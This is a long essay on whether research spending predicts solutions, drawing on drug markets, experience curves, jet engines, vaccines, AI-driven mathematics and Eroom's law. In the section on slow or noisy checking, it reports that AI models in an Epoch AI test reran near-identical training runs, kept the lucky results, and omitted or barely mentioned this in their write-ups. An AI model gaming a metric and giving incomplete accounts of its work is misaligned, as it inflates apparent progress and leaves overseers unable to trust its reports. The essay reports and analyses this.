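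Spending the money quickly may also waste some of it. Bloom and colleagues say that doubling the number of researchers might not double the number of ideas, because researchers may duplicate each other's work or the additional ones may be less talented. They think this is a bigger problem when research doubles in a single year than when it grows gradually. A sudden boom should therefore achieve less than the same money spread over decades, although it will achieve it sooner.

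### Are ideas scarcer, or just harder to use?

Some economists think Bloom and colleagues are measuring the wrong thing. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives an example from farming. Suppose researchers keep developing better seeds but farmers don't buy them, because they haven't heard of them or don't want to take the risk. Yields stagnate, and it looks as if the researchers have run out of ideas.

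In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to count ideas directly by linking patents to census records for all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research had risen. So had the number of breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. They also estimated that a 1 percent increase in a firm's research budget was associated with 0.26 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48 percent more by the 2010s.

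This is a serious challenge to the view that research is becoming less effective, but it doesn't support the idea that progress is proportional to money. Even with the higher figure, a firm that doubles its research budget gets only about 40 percent more patents. Fort and colleagues warn that their estimates are not causal and that patents represent only some ideas. Patentable ideas may have become easier to find while the ideas that matter most for growth have become harder to find.

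*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), which covers American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, reports that returns to research have risen sharply. It concludes that innovations must be becoming obsolete faster as firms compete more intensely over technology. If so, a firm can earn a good return on its research while much of that return comes at its rivals' expense. Clancy's OECD review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds that the two sides agree about the data more than the intensity of the debate suggests. By at least one measure, constant research effort does not produce constant progress.

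For someone waiting for a solution, it makes little difference whether researchers failed to find it or a company failed to turn it into something people use. Patent counts are a good measure of whether money produces inventions, but the measure used by Bloom and colleagues is closer to whether the problem will go away, which is what people are trying to infer from spending.

### How many drugs a bigger market brings

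The variant of this inference about getting rich depends on whether a larger reward leads to more solutions. Economists have tested this most thoroughly with medicines, since health agencies keep good records of new drugs. The effect is hard to test because a good new drug creates its own market, so large markets and new drugs would be correlated even if companies ignored profit.

In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used changes in the age of the American population to estimate how market size affects the number of new drugs. As the baby boomers aged, the market for drugs for the young shrank and the market for drugs for middle-aged people grew, for reasons that had nothing to do with pharmaceutical research. When the potential market for a category of drugs grew by 1 percent, the number of new non-generic drugs in it rose by about 4 percent, and the number with a new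 active ingredient rose by 4 to 6 percent.

Those figures measure the response to the potential market, which reflects only how many people there are of each age and how much they earn, so they don't mean that doubling the reward would bring far more than double the drugs. Acemoglu and Linn have other data suggesting that when the potential market grows by 1 percent, actual sales grow by about 4 percent. The number of new drugs therefore rises roughly in proportion to sales, which is still a large effect. Many of these drugs were not very new, though. Their sample had 2,203 new non-generic drugs but only 442 drugs with an active ingredient not previously sold in the United States.

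Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, got a much lower estimate. They counted drugs with new active ingredients and used sales figures for 1997 to 2007 from fourteen countries. To isolate the effect of demand, they used only the differences in sales that they could predict from national income and the number of people dying of each type of disease. A 1 percent larger market brought 0.23 percent more new drugs. At that rate, doubling the market brings about 17 percent more drugs, and a market ten times as large brings only 70 percent more. On average, each additional drug required $2.5 billion of additional revenue.

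Dubois and colleagues suggest that competition reduces profit margins as more drugs enter a market, or that companies use up the best ideas first. They also list earlier studies, many of which found effects of around 0.5 percent. Some of the largest effects are on earlier stages of drug development. For example, when the American government began to subsidise prescription drugs for elderly people, a 1 percent larger market led to 2.8 percent more early-stage clinical trials. Dubois and colleagues point out that more money may greatly increase the number of trials while the proportion that lead to a useful drug falls.

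These results are good evidence that rewards influence what companies work on, so they support the direction premise as well as the cause premise. They give less reason to expect a cure for any particular disease. New drugs may treat a disease without curing it, and the tenth drug of a given type may do little that the first nine don't. None of these studies measures how much healthier patients became.

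### Experience curves

The most encouraging evidence comes from manufacturing costs. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found similar patterns, known as experience curves, for many other products. The most famous example is solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling.

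Large price cuts take a lot of spending. If the price falls 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles, cutting it to a tenth takes a little over ten doublings, by which point manufacturers have made nearly 1,300 times as many panels as they had at the start. Solar manufacturers could do that because they started from almost nothing and, with the help of subsidies, had customers at every stage.

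In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested how well such rules predict the future. They applied several formulas to cost and production records for 62 technologies up to various past dates, then compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's rule did best, but assuming that costs fall by a constant percentage each year worked almost as well. Production of most of these technologies was growing exponentially, so the two rules made nearly the same predictions. This also makes it hard to tell from the data whether producing more of something makes it cheaper or whether people buy more of things that are getting cheaper anyway.

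In 2016, Doyne Farmer and François Lafond estimated how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They assumed that costs fall at a steady average rate, with random shocks that accumulate over time, and found that a single formula described the forecast errors reasonably well across 53 technologies. This means that someone can make a useful forecast about solar power without knowing which improvements engineers will come up with.

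Failed technologies are mostly missing from these data, because a technology has a cost record worth analysing only after somebody has sold it for years. Commercial fusion power, for example, has no price record because nobody has sold any. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement. That was sensible for their purpose of studying how improving technologies improve, but it means their results are little help in estimating how often technologies improve at all.

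If a product already works and is getting cheaper, the missing failures matter less, and an experience curve is a decent reason to expect further improvement, though the trend may not last. American nuclear power stations became more expensive to build during the 1970s, even as the industry gained experience. Experience curves are almost no help for a product that doesn't work yet, because it may never have one.

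### Can money predict ideas?

In 2025, commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. One thought that researchers might soon make it far more efficient, and that heavy investment by well-informed companies was some reason to expect this. Another, Yarrow Bouchard, argued that nobody can infer that a field will produce new ideas from its funding or its number of researchers or papers.

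Bouchard accepted that more investment is better than less, but thought nobody knows how much is enough, so a breakthrough might take two, twenty or two hundred years. The potential rewards of fusion have been enormous for decades, and it still doesn't supply anyone's electricity. Bouchard was particularly critical of people who see that the cause of a trend is running out and assume a new cause will keep the trend going. Bouchard asked whether anyone would have been expecting a breakthrough in reinforcement learning if language models had made no progress in the previous seven years.

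Bouchard also doubted that the money was going to the right things, since most of it seemed to pay for data centres, training runs and product development, and very little for basic research. More computers let researchers test more ideas at once, but that doesn't help much if they are short of ideas worth testing.

The other commenter replied that AI companies keep their best results secret, so outsiders may underestimate how close they are. This is true, but as Bouchard pointed out, it has been true for years, so it isn't a reason to expect a breakthrough now. The commenter eventually stopped arguing from investment and relied instead on two recent papers about how reinforcement learning scales. One suggested that a better training recipe made the gains more predictable, and the other suggested that data quality mattered more than the amount of computing.

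Bouchard's claim is too strong as a general statement about technology. Someone who predicted in 1971 that chips would keep improving by 35 percent a year would have been right for more than four decades, without being able to name any of the ideas involved. Demographers' forecasts of who will be middle-aged in fifteen years help somewhat in predicting which new drugs will appear. Farmer and Lafond's formula roughly estimates how wrong a cost forecast will be. None of this would be possible if the link between inputs and new ideas were as loose as Bouchard suggests.

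But these regularities are averages over many ideas. Thousands of small improvements kept Moore's law going, and if one had failed, engineers could have tried something else. The regularities also have the sort of causal explanation that Bouchard asks for. Chips kept improving partly because companies kept hiring more researchers, and anyone extending the trend has to assume that the hiring will continue. A tenfold gain in the efficiency of reinforcement learning might also come from many small improvements, in which case past rates of improvement would be a fair guide. If it depends on one new idea, the averages are of very little help, and Bouchard is mostly right.

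Bouchard also dislikes putting numbers on this kind of ignorance, and would presumably object to the log-uniform model. Its probabilities do come largely from an assumption, but a company or government deciding whether to spend another billion has to act as if success had some probability, and it is better to state that probability openly. The model also favours the argument from spending less than Bouchard may expect, because an ignorant forecaster who uses it will give most doublings a low chance of success. The commenter's two papers could justify raising that chance because they are about how the method works, and they would be just as informative if AI companies had spent half as much.

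## Problems that heavy spending did solve

People who argue from spending can point to some impressive successes. Jet engines became extremely reliable, several Covid-19 vaccines arrived within a year, and in 2026 AI systems solved many famous problems in mathematics. Heavy spending clearly helped in all three cases, but each also had advantages that many expensive failures lacked.

### Jet engines

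The first jet aircraft flew in 1939. The Jumo 004, which powered Germany's first jet fighters, usually wore out after 10 to 25 hours of running. By the 1960s, airline crews had to shut down a jet engine in flight roughly once every few thousand hours. Good modern engines run for more than 100,000 hours between such shutdowns, and General Electric's GE90 averages about a million.

Governments paid for much of the early work on jet engines because their air forces wanted them, and engine makers later spent heavily themselves. Pratt & Whitney reportedly spent about $10 billion developing its geared turbofan. The money went towards reliability because unreliable engines cost airlines a lot. From 1962, the British maker Bristol Siddeley offered to maintain engines for a fixed fee per flying hour, and its competitors later sold similar contracts. Under these contracts, the maker loses money when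 an engine breaks down.

Engineers can also find many faults on the ground, by running an engine for thousands of hours or firing dead birds into it. Around 1970, Rolls-Royce found that birds shattered the carbon-fibre fan blades of its new RB211, so it switched to titanium. The cost of developing the engine bankrupted the company in 1971, and the British government nationalised it. The RB211 was a terrible investment for its original investors, but engineers solved the technical problem and the engine flew for decades.

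Regulators gave engine makers a measurable target for reliability. From 1953, American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport. In 1985, regulators began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft whose engines shut down no more than about once in 20,000 hours. They later allowed 180 minutes if the rate was no more than once in 50,000 hours, and more than 180 minutes if it was no more than once in 100,000.

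By a rough calculation, making a twin-engine aircraft's engines eight times as reliable makes a double failure 64 times rarer. On an eight-hour flight, the two engines run for a total of 16 hours. If each fails once in 2,500 hours, the chance of losing one is 1 in 156 and the chance of losing the other during a two-hour diversion is 1 in 1,250, so the chance of losing both is about 1 in 195,000. If each fails once in 20,000 hours, the chance of losing both is 1 in 12.5 million.

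This assumes that the engines fail independently, which isn't always true. In 1983, mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three stopped. The crew restarted one and landed.

### Airline safety

Most crashes have causes other than engine failure, so reliable engines are only part of the reason flying is safe. In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk that a passenger boarding a scheduled flight anywhere in the world would die in an accident or attack on that flight.

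| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 in about half a century. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the makers' spending, because certification, accident investigation and pilot training were all improving at the same time. But the history of particular improvements gives some idea.

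After two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in the air in 1954, British government investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until it split. They concluded that metal fatigue had caused the crashes. The Comet's competitors could use that finding too, although they usually can't use a company's private research. Under international rules dating from 1951, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

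Regulators were often needed to get a good invention into every aircraft. By the early 1970s, the engineer Don Bateman and his colleagues at an avionics company had used private money to develop a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Some airlines bought it, but the rest did so only after the Federal Aviation Administration required it on large American airliners. The agency brought in the rule after a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board.

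Other improvements involved little new hardware. In 1978, a United Airlines crew in Oregon were so busy with a landing gear problem that they ran out of fuel. Airlines responded to accidents like this by training captains to listen to their crews and junior officers to speak up. Taxpayers also funded much of air traffic control.

The evidence that lawsuits made flying safer is weaker. For decades, an international treaty limited what airlines owed for a death on an international flight to about $8,300 in most cases, and flying became much safer anyway. In 1994, Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the chance of an accident then fell by about 14 percent, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Findings about small private planes may not apply to airlines, though, and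 liability may still influence manufacturers through their insurers.

Comparing countries also suggests that good aircraft are not enough to make flying safe. From 2018 to 2022, the riskiest group of countries in Barnett and Reig Torra's study had about 36 times as many deaths per boarding as the safest group, although airlines everywhere buy most of their large jets from Boeing and Airbus. Some of the gap must come from older fleets and worse airports, not just weaker regulators. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to make its 737 Max safe, but two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after American regulators had left much of the certification work to the company.

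The turbojet, LeCun's precedent for AI, is good evidence that engineers can make a dangerous machine extremely reliable, but much weaker evidence that makers will do so without outside pressure. Taylor reports that at the same event LeCun opposed regulation that would hold back AI research. That is consistent with the history of the jet engine, since nobody needed a licence to research turbojets in the 1930s. But airlines cannot carry passengers in an aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and when one crashes, public investigators find out why.

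### Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announced successful trial results on 9 November, and Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months after the genome came out. The mumps vaccine, which people often cite as the previous record, took about four years in the 1960s.

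Hussain Lalani and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2023 that the US government had spent at least $31.9 billion on the mRNA Covid vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna make. Of this, $29.2 billion bought doses and $2.2 billion supported clinical trials. Only $337 million was spent before the pandemic, over about 35 years, and that figure includes only research closely linked to these vaccines.

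The heavy spending would probably have achieved much less without that 1 percent. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that it didn't set off a harmful immune reaction. Other researchers had learned to wrap it in tiny fat particles that carry it into cells. Scientists working on MERS, a related disease, had found how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. By January 2020, the remaining work was mostly the kind that money can speed up.

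Normally a company builds factories for a vaccine only after good trial results, which saves money if the vaccine fails but takes years. The American government paid companies to manufacture doses while the trials were still running, so that the doses would be ready as soon as regulators authorised them. It gave Moderna about $955 million for development and promised another $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no American development money, but the government agreed in July 2020 to pay $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses if regulators authorised them. Pfizer therefore had a guaranteed buyer for those doses if its vaccine was authorised, but still bore the risk that the vaccine wouldn't work.

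The government backed six main vaccine candidates, two made by each of three methods. This protected it against one method failing, but all six candidates targeted the same spike protein, so they would all have failed if immunity to the spike hadn't protected people.

Some well-funded efforts to develop a COVID-19 vaccine failed. Merck abandoned both of its vaccines in January 2021. CureVac, a German company partly owned by the German government, developed an mRNA vaccine that was only about 48 percent effective.

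American regulators announced in June 2020 that a Covid-19 vaccine should prevent at least half of cases, so developers knew the threshold in advance. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 volunteers. By the main analysis, 162 people given a placebo had fallen ill, compared with 8 given the vaccine, so the vaccine was about 95 percent effective. The trial was quick partly because the virus was spreading so fast. With a rarer disease, the researchers might have waited years for 170 cases.

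By one widely cited estimate, Covid-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year. They were only a partial solution, because protection against infection faded within months, especially as new variants appeared, although protection against severe illness lasted longer.

The biology is less favourable for an HIV vaccine than for a Covid-19 vaccine. In 1984, the American health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Funders have since spent billions of dollars on the search, but there is still no effective vaccine. Most people recover from Covid-19, which was an early sign that an immune system can defeat the virus. Hardly anyone's immune system clears HIV, which mutates very quickly and hides its genes inside the patient's own cells.

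### Mathematics in 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months, which has no precedent in the history of science. During these months, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the largest single batch of results, which OpenAI released on 6 October. It covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given to a model. The model completely solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

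Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost about the same, the whole batch cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per result. These figures leave out the far larger cost of developing the model.

Spending on computing can produce results in mathematics because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in the programming language Lean precisely enough for a computer to check every step. About 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof.

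Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability p of success, and costs c to make and v to check. The average cost of a solution is then

(c + v) / p.

If one in 1,000 attempts at a proof succeeds, each attempt costs $100 and a computer can check it for $1, a correct proof costs about $101,000. If an expert has to check each attempt instead, at $5,000 worth of time, a correct proof costs $5.1 million. The expert will also make mistakes. Even if they wrongly accept only 1 percent of the bad proofs, they will accept about ten bad ones for every good one. With a reliable automatic checker, a company can accept a very low success rate and buy more attempts. It can also train its models on the checker's results, which should raise the success rate.

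Someone still has to state the problem correctly, because the proof checker Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. The website Left to Solve invites people to use their own AI agents to work on open problems, and relies on a proof checker to check the solutions. It lists 57,410 problems, but only 1,939, about 3 percent, were already stated in Lean.

It is also debatable which problem the money solved. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that mathematicians accept a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that hundreds of unreadable proofs will use up the attention this requires. This isn't a convincing reason to doubt theorems that a computer has checked. It is a better objection if the aim is for people to understand mathematics, because nobody has an automatic test for understanding.

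Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. He still expects some uses to follow once people understand the ideas behind the results, unless people leave that understanding to AI too. Terence Tao (2026) warns that mathematicians may run short of good open problems. Anyone can invent endless new problems, such as calculating a very distant digit of pi, but hardly any of them would teach mathematicians anything. If the good problems run out, the number of problems solved will be a worse measure of progress.

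As in other fields with many problems, a good overall record is weak evidence that any particular problem will be solved. The model solved fewer than a tenth of OpenAI's 4,000 problems, so a prediction that it would solve one chosen at random would usually have been wrong.

### When checking is slow or noisy

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that measuring it mainly on easily verified tasks is a misleading guide to how close it is to automating AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

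A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that part of the trouble is the quality of the checks (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper describing that method.

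By a generous estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. Owen and Bye lowered the estimate to 15 percent after accounting for the slowdown and excluding gains from rerunning experiments. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of the human method, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

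This task had a numerical score, so it was not open-ended like writing a good paper. But the score took a lot of computing to obtain and was partly random. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and picked out the lucky ones. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. A useless method can therefore look like an improvement, and more computing makes this worse unless somebody runs a fresh test. The models barely mentioned the repeated runs in their write-ups or left them out, so Epoch AI's researchers had to check everything themselves. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because it rejects a false proof no matter how many times it is submitted.

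Two models and one task are not much evidence, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Better models may well close the gap.

### The moon and the ghetto

The American government spent about $25 billion on the Apollo programme and landed people on the moon. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why the same country could not solve the problems of its poor city neighbourhoods. Politics is certainly part of the explanation, and the government may have cared less about the poor. But engineers also knew roughly how to build a moon rocket, while nobody had comparable knowledge of how to make a bad school good.

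*On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002) treats this unevenness as something economists need to explain. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasts the great advances against disease with the lack of progress in how people educate children.

In 2008, Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, proposed three rules in *Nature* for telling which problems technology is likely to fix. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

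1. The technology must itself contain most of what connects the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines are Sarewitz and Nelson's main example of success. A vaccine works in much the same way whoever gives the injection, so even a badly run health system can use it. People can see whether it prevents the disease, and researchers have been improving the same basic technique for more than two centuries. Methods of teaching reading lack these advantages. Their results depend on the teacher, the school and the child, and experts still disagree about which method is best.

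When a problem fails the rules, Sarewitz recommends presenting research on it as a long-term search for basic knowledge with a significant chance of failure, rather than abandoning the research. The table applies the rules to the cases above.

| Case | Technology contains the solution | Clear test of success | Core to build on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines | Yes | Yes, shutdowns per hour | Yes, from the 1940s |
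| Airline safety | Only partly | Yes, but fatal accidents are rare | Yes |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Mostly | Yes, cases in a trial | Yes, though no mRNA vaccine was yet on sale |
| Mathematics in 2026 | Yes, if the aim is a proof | Yes, and very cheap | Yes, language models and proof checkers |
| Inventing AI training methods | Yes | Noisy and expensive | Yes |

Airline safety doesn't fit the first rule well. Much of the improvement came from training, procedures and regulators, and Sarewitz and Nelson expect progress to be much harder when it depends on such things. Flying still became safer. A plausible reason is that a crash is impossible to overlook and investigators can usually find the cause, whereas nobody can investigate a case of poor reading in the same way.

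Someone applying the rules to mathematics in 2016 would have wrongly expected little from machines in the short or medium term. Computers could already check proofs, but no machine was much good at finding them, so the problem failed the third rule. The missing core then came from another field, when companies developed language models for quite different purposes.

The result can also depend on how someone describes the core technology. If they call it "vaccines", HIV passes the third rule as easily as Covid-19 does. If they call it "a method already known to produce immunity to a similar virus", only Covid-19 passes, which is the more useful answer. But choosing the right description requires the expert knowledge that a simple rule is supposed to replace.

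Sarewitz and Nelson's application of their three rules to climate change hasn't held up very well. According to a blog post with the same title as their article, *Three rules for technological fixes*, they thought research on removing carbon dioxide from the air would be more productive than research on low-carbon energy. Solar panels then became about 90 percent cheaper in a little over a decade, while machines that capture carbon from the air remained expensive and rare. This is partly because solar panels had paying customers at every stage, and none of the three rules mentions customers.

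In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue that the three rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. They cite Alessandro Volta, who invented the electric battery with no body of theory to draw on and no standard design to improve. They recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising technologies, with experts scoring each technology from 0 to 1 on every rule. A higher score on any rule raises the combined score, but a zero on any rule makes it zero, as happens when scores are multiplied together. This seems too strict, because Volta's battery might well have scored zero.

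## Drug discovery and the quality of its tests

For sixty years drug companies got fewer and fewer new drugs for each dollar of research, even though drug discovery looks like an ideal case for the argument from spending. A drug for a common disease can earn tens of billions of dollars a year, patents protect the profits, and the market-size studies found that bigger markets bring more new drugs.

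### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards. They divided the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the industry's research spending, adjusted for inflation. The result halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, so a dollar bought about a hundredth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950. Bloom and colleagues found a slower decline for drugs, but they started in 1970 and adjusted spending for wages rather than prices.

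Drug companies kept producing new drugs, but the cost of each one rose steeply. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 while spending kept growing.

This is strange because the tools were improving enormously. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Testing a library of compounds against a protein cost a tenth of what it had in the mid-1990s.

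Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes in 2012:

1. **Better than the Beatles.** A new drug has to compete with every old one whose patent has expired. Songwriters would have the same trouble if Beatles records were free and nobody ever tired of them.
2. **The cautious regulator.** Each drug disaster led regulators to ask for more evidence, and they rarely relaxed the rules afterwards.
3. **Throwing money at it.** Companies added staff and projects because research had paid well in the past and being first to market was worth a lot.
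4. **Brute force.** Companies overestimated how much they would gain from testing huge numbers of molecules against single proteins in the laboratory.

The first cause is a problem for the threshold premise, because in medicine every success raises the threshold for the next drug. In his later essay, Scannell considers this arguably the most important cause. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90 percent. Nobody has much reason to develop another antidepressant when good ones cost almost nothing, so research moves to diseases that have resisted drugs for decades. The third cause is a problem for anyone who takes a large budget as reassurance, because budget growth was part of the reason that each dollar achieved less.

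### What the industry gets for its money now

Drugmakers worldwide spent nearly $288 billion on research and development in 2024, according to BioSpace's *Undeterred by Political, Economic Headwinds, Pharma Ups R&D Investment in 2024* (2025). In 2025 the FDA approved 46 novel drugs, or 58 including vaccines, gene therapies and other products that a separate centre handles. Companies launched 79 new active substances somewhere in the world that year (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026). Dividing the 2024 spending by those 79 launches gives about $3.6 billion per drug, a crude estimate because companies spent most of the money behind the 2025 launches years earlier.

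Most drugs that enter human trials are never approved. The trials have three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people can tolerate the drug, phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether it helps patients, and phase 3 repeats that test on a larger scale. According to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*, the chance that a drug entering phase 1 will be approved has fallen from 10.4 percent in 2014 to 6.7 percent, or 1 in 15. The chance depends heavily on the disease, and Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts it at 19.1 percent for blood disorders, 4.7 percent for cancer and 4.5 percent for respiratory disease.

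Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010, and annual approvals have roughly doubled since then. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* reports that the average cost of a new drug at large companies rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. After inflation, the cost rose by roughly half, whereas under Eroom's law it would have more than tripled. Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller found in *Trends in clinical success rates* that a drug's chance of getting from phase 1 to launch fell from 16.4 percent in the late 1990s to 7.5 percent in 2008–2011, then recovered to 11.6 percent in 2012–2014.

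But the recovery looks fragile. Half of the FDA's novel drugs in 2025 were for rare diseases, so each approval tends to help fewer people than it used to. Success rates have since lost the improvement that Smietana and colleagues saw. Deloitte puts the industry's return on research at 7.0 percent in 2025, but at only 2.9 percent without the new obesity drugs. These figures support little more than the conclusion that output per dollar has stopped collapsing.

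### Choosing drugs by proxy

Nobody can try thousands of untested molecules on patients, so companies choose candidates by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result they want, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, whether it kills cancer cells in a dish, or whether it helps sick mice recover. Scannell and Bosley call the quality of a proxy its predictive validity and measure it as a correlation, where 0 means the proxy is useless and 1 means it is perfect. Predictive validity is high if the proxy would rank the candidates in nearly the same order as their effects on patients would.

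Suppose that every candidate has two scores, one on the proxy and one for how much it would really help patients, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If the scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, a candidate that scores y on the proxy has an expected true score of

ρ × y.

Screening more candidates raises y only slowly. The best of 1,000 candidates scores 3.24 on average and the best of 100,000 scores 4.38, so screening a hundred times as many candidates raises the top score by only about a third. And ρ then reduces whatever score the screening produces.

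Suppose 1 candidate in 100 would work in patients, and a company takes only its top-scoring candidate into human trials. The table shows the chance that that candidate works.

| Correlation of the proxy with patients' results | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 32% | 44% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 11% | 15% |

If the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the company has to screen slightly more than ten times as many candidates to do as well as before. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the company has to screen more than ten times as many, though a hundred times as many is slightly more than enough. Scannell and Bosley get the same result from a more general model, in which a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in screening. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference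 of 0.1 as noise, while everyone would notice a tenfold gain in speed.

Adding more tests is a poor substitute for having a good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and a tenth pass each test. With a single test whose correlation with the true result is 0.9, a company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. It has to screen 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three tests at 0.6. In both cases, more of the candidates that pass are bad than with the single test. A second test can even make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first but only weakly with patients' results. Agreement between a cell test and a mouse test is therefore weak evidence that a drug will work in patients if researchers built both tests on the same theory of the disease.

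The theory is hard to check directly, because measuring these correlations well would mean giving patients many drugs that had failed in mice. Scannell and Bosley call estimates of them educated guesses at best. Some indirect evidence supports the theory. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval if human genetics linked their target to the disease. AstraZeneca began demanding better evidence about targets around 2011 and ran fewer projects. The share of its candidates that got through phase 3 rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016. Some of that improvement may be luck, since AstraZeneca is only one company and started from a very low rate.

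Bad proxies can't fully explain Eroom's law either. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed six decades of published trial records and found that 80 to 91 percent of candidates failed, with the worst rates in the 2000s and 2010s. So the share that succeeded fell by about half at most, while output per dollar fell more than thirtyfold between the 1960s and 2010. Most of the fall in output per dollar must come from the rising cost of each candidate. Poor predictive validity does more to explain why vast improvements in chemistry and genetics failed to raise the success rate.

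Filipova and colleagues also report that 77 percent of failures had biological causes, such as a drug being unsafe or not working, and cite this as a reason to replace animal tests. Several of these researchers work for groups that campaign against animal experiments or for companies that sell alternatives. The figures show that existing tests let through many bad candidates, but not that the alternatives would let through fewer.

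### Why money doesn't buy better tests

Scannell's essay explains why companies don't invest heavily in better proxies, even with so much at stake. A company can patent a molecule, but it can't easily stop competitors from using what it learns from a better model of a disease. Once it has used the model to find a promising mechanism and shown in early trials that the mechanism works in people, competitors can make their own molecules that act the same way, without having paid for the model. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, chosen with laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. So the direction premise can fail even in a field where nearly all the money appears to be going to the right problem.

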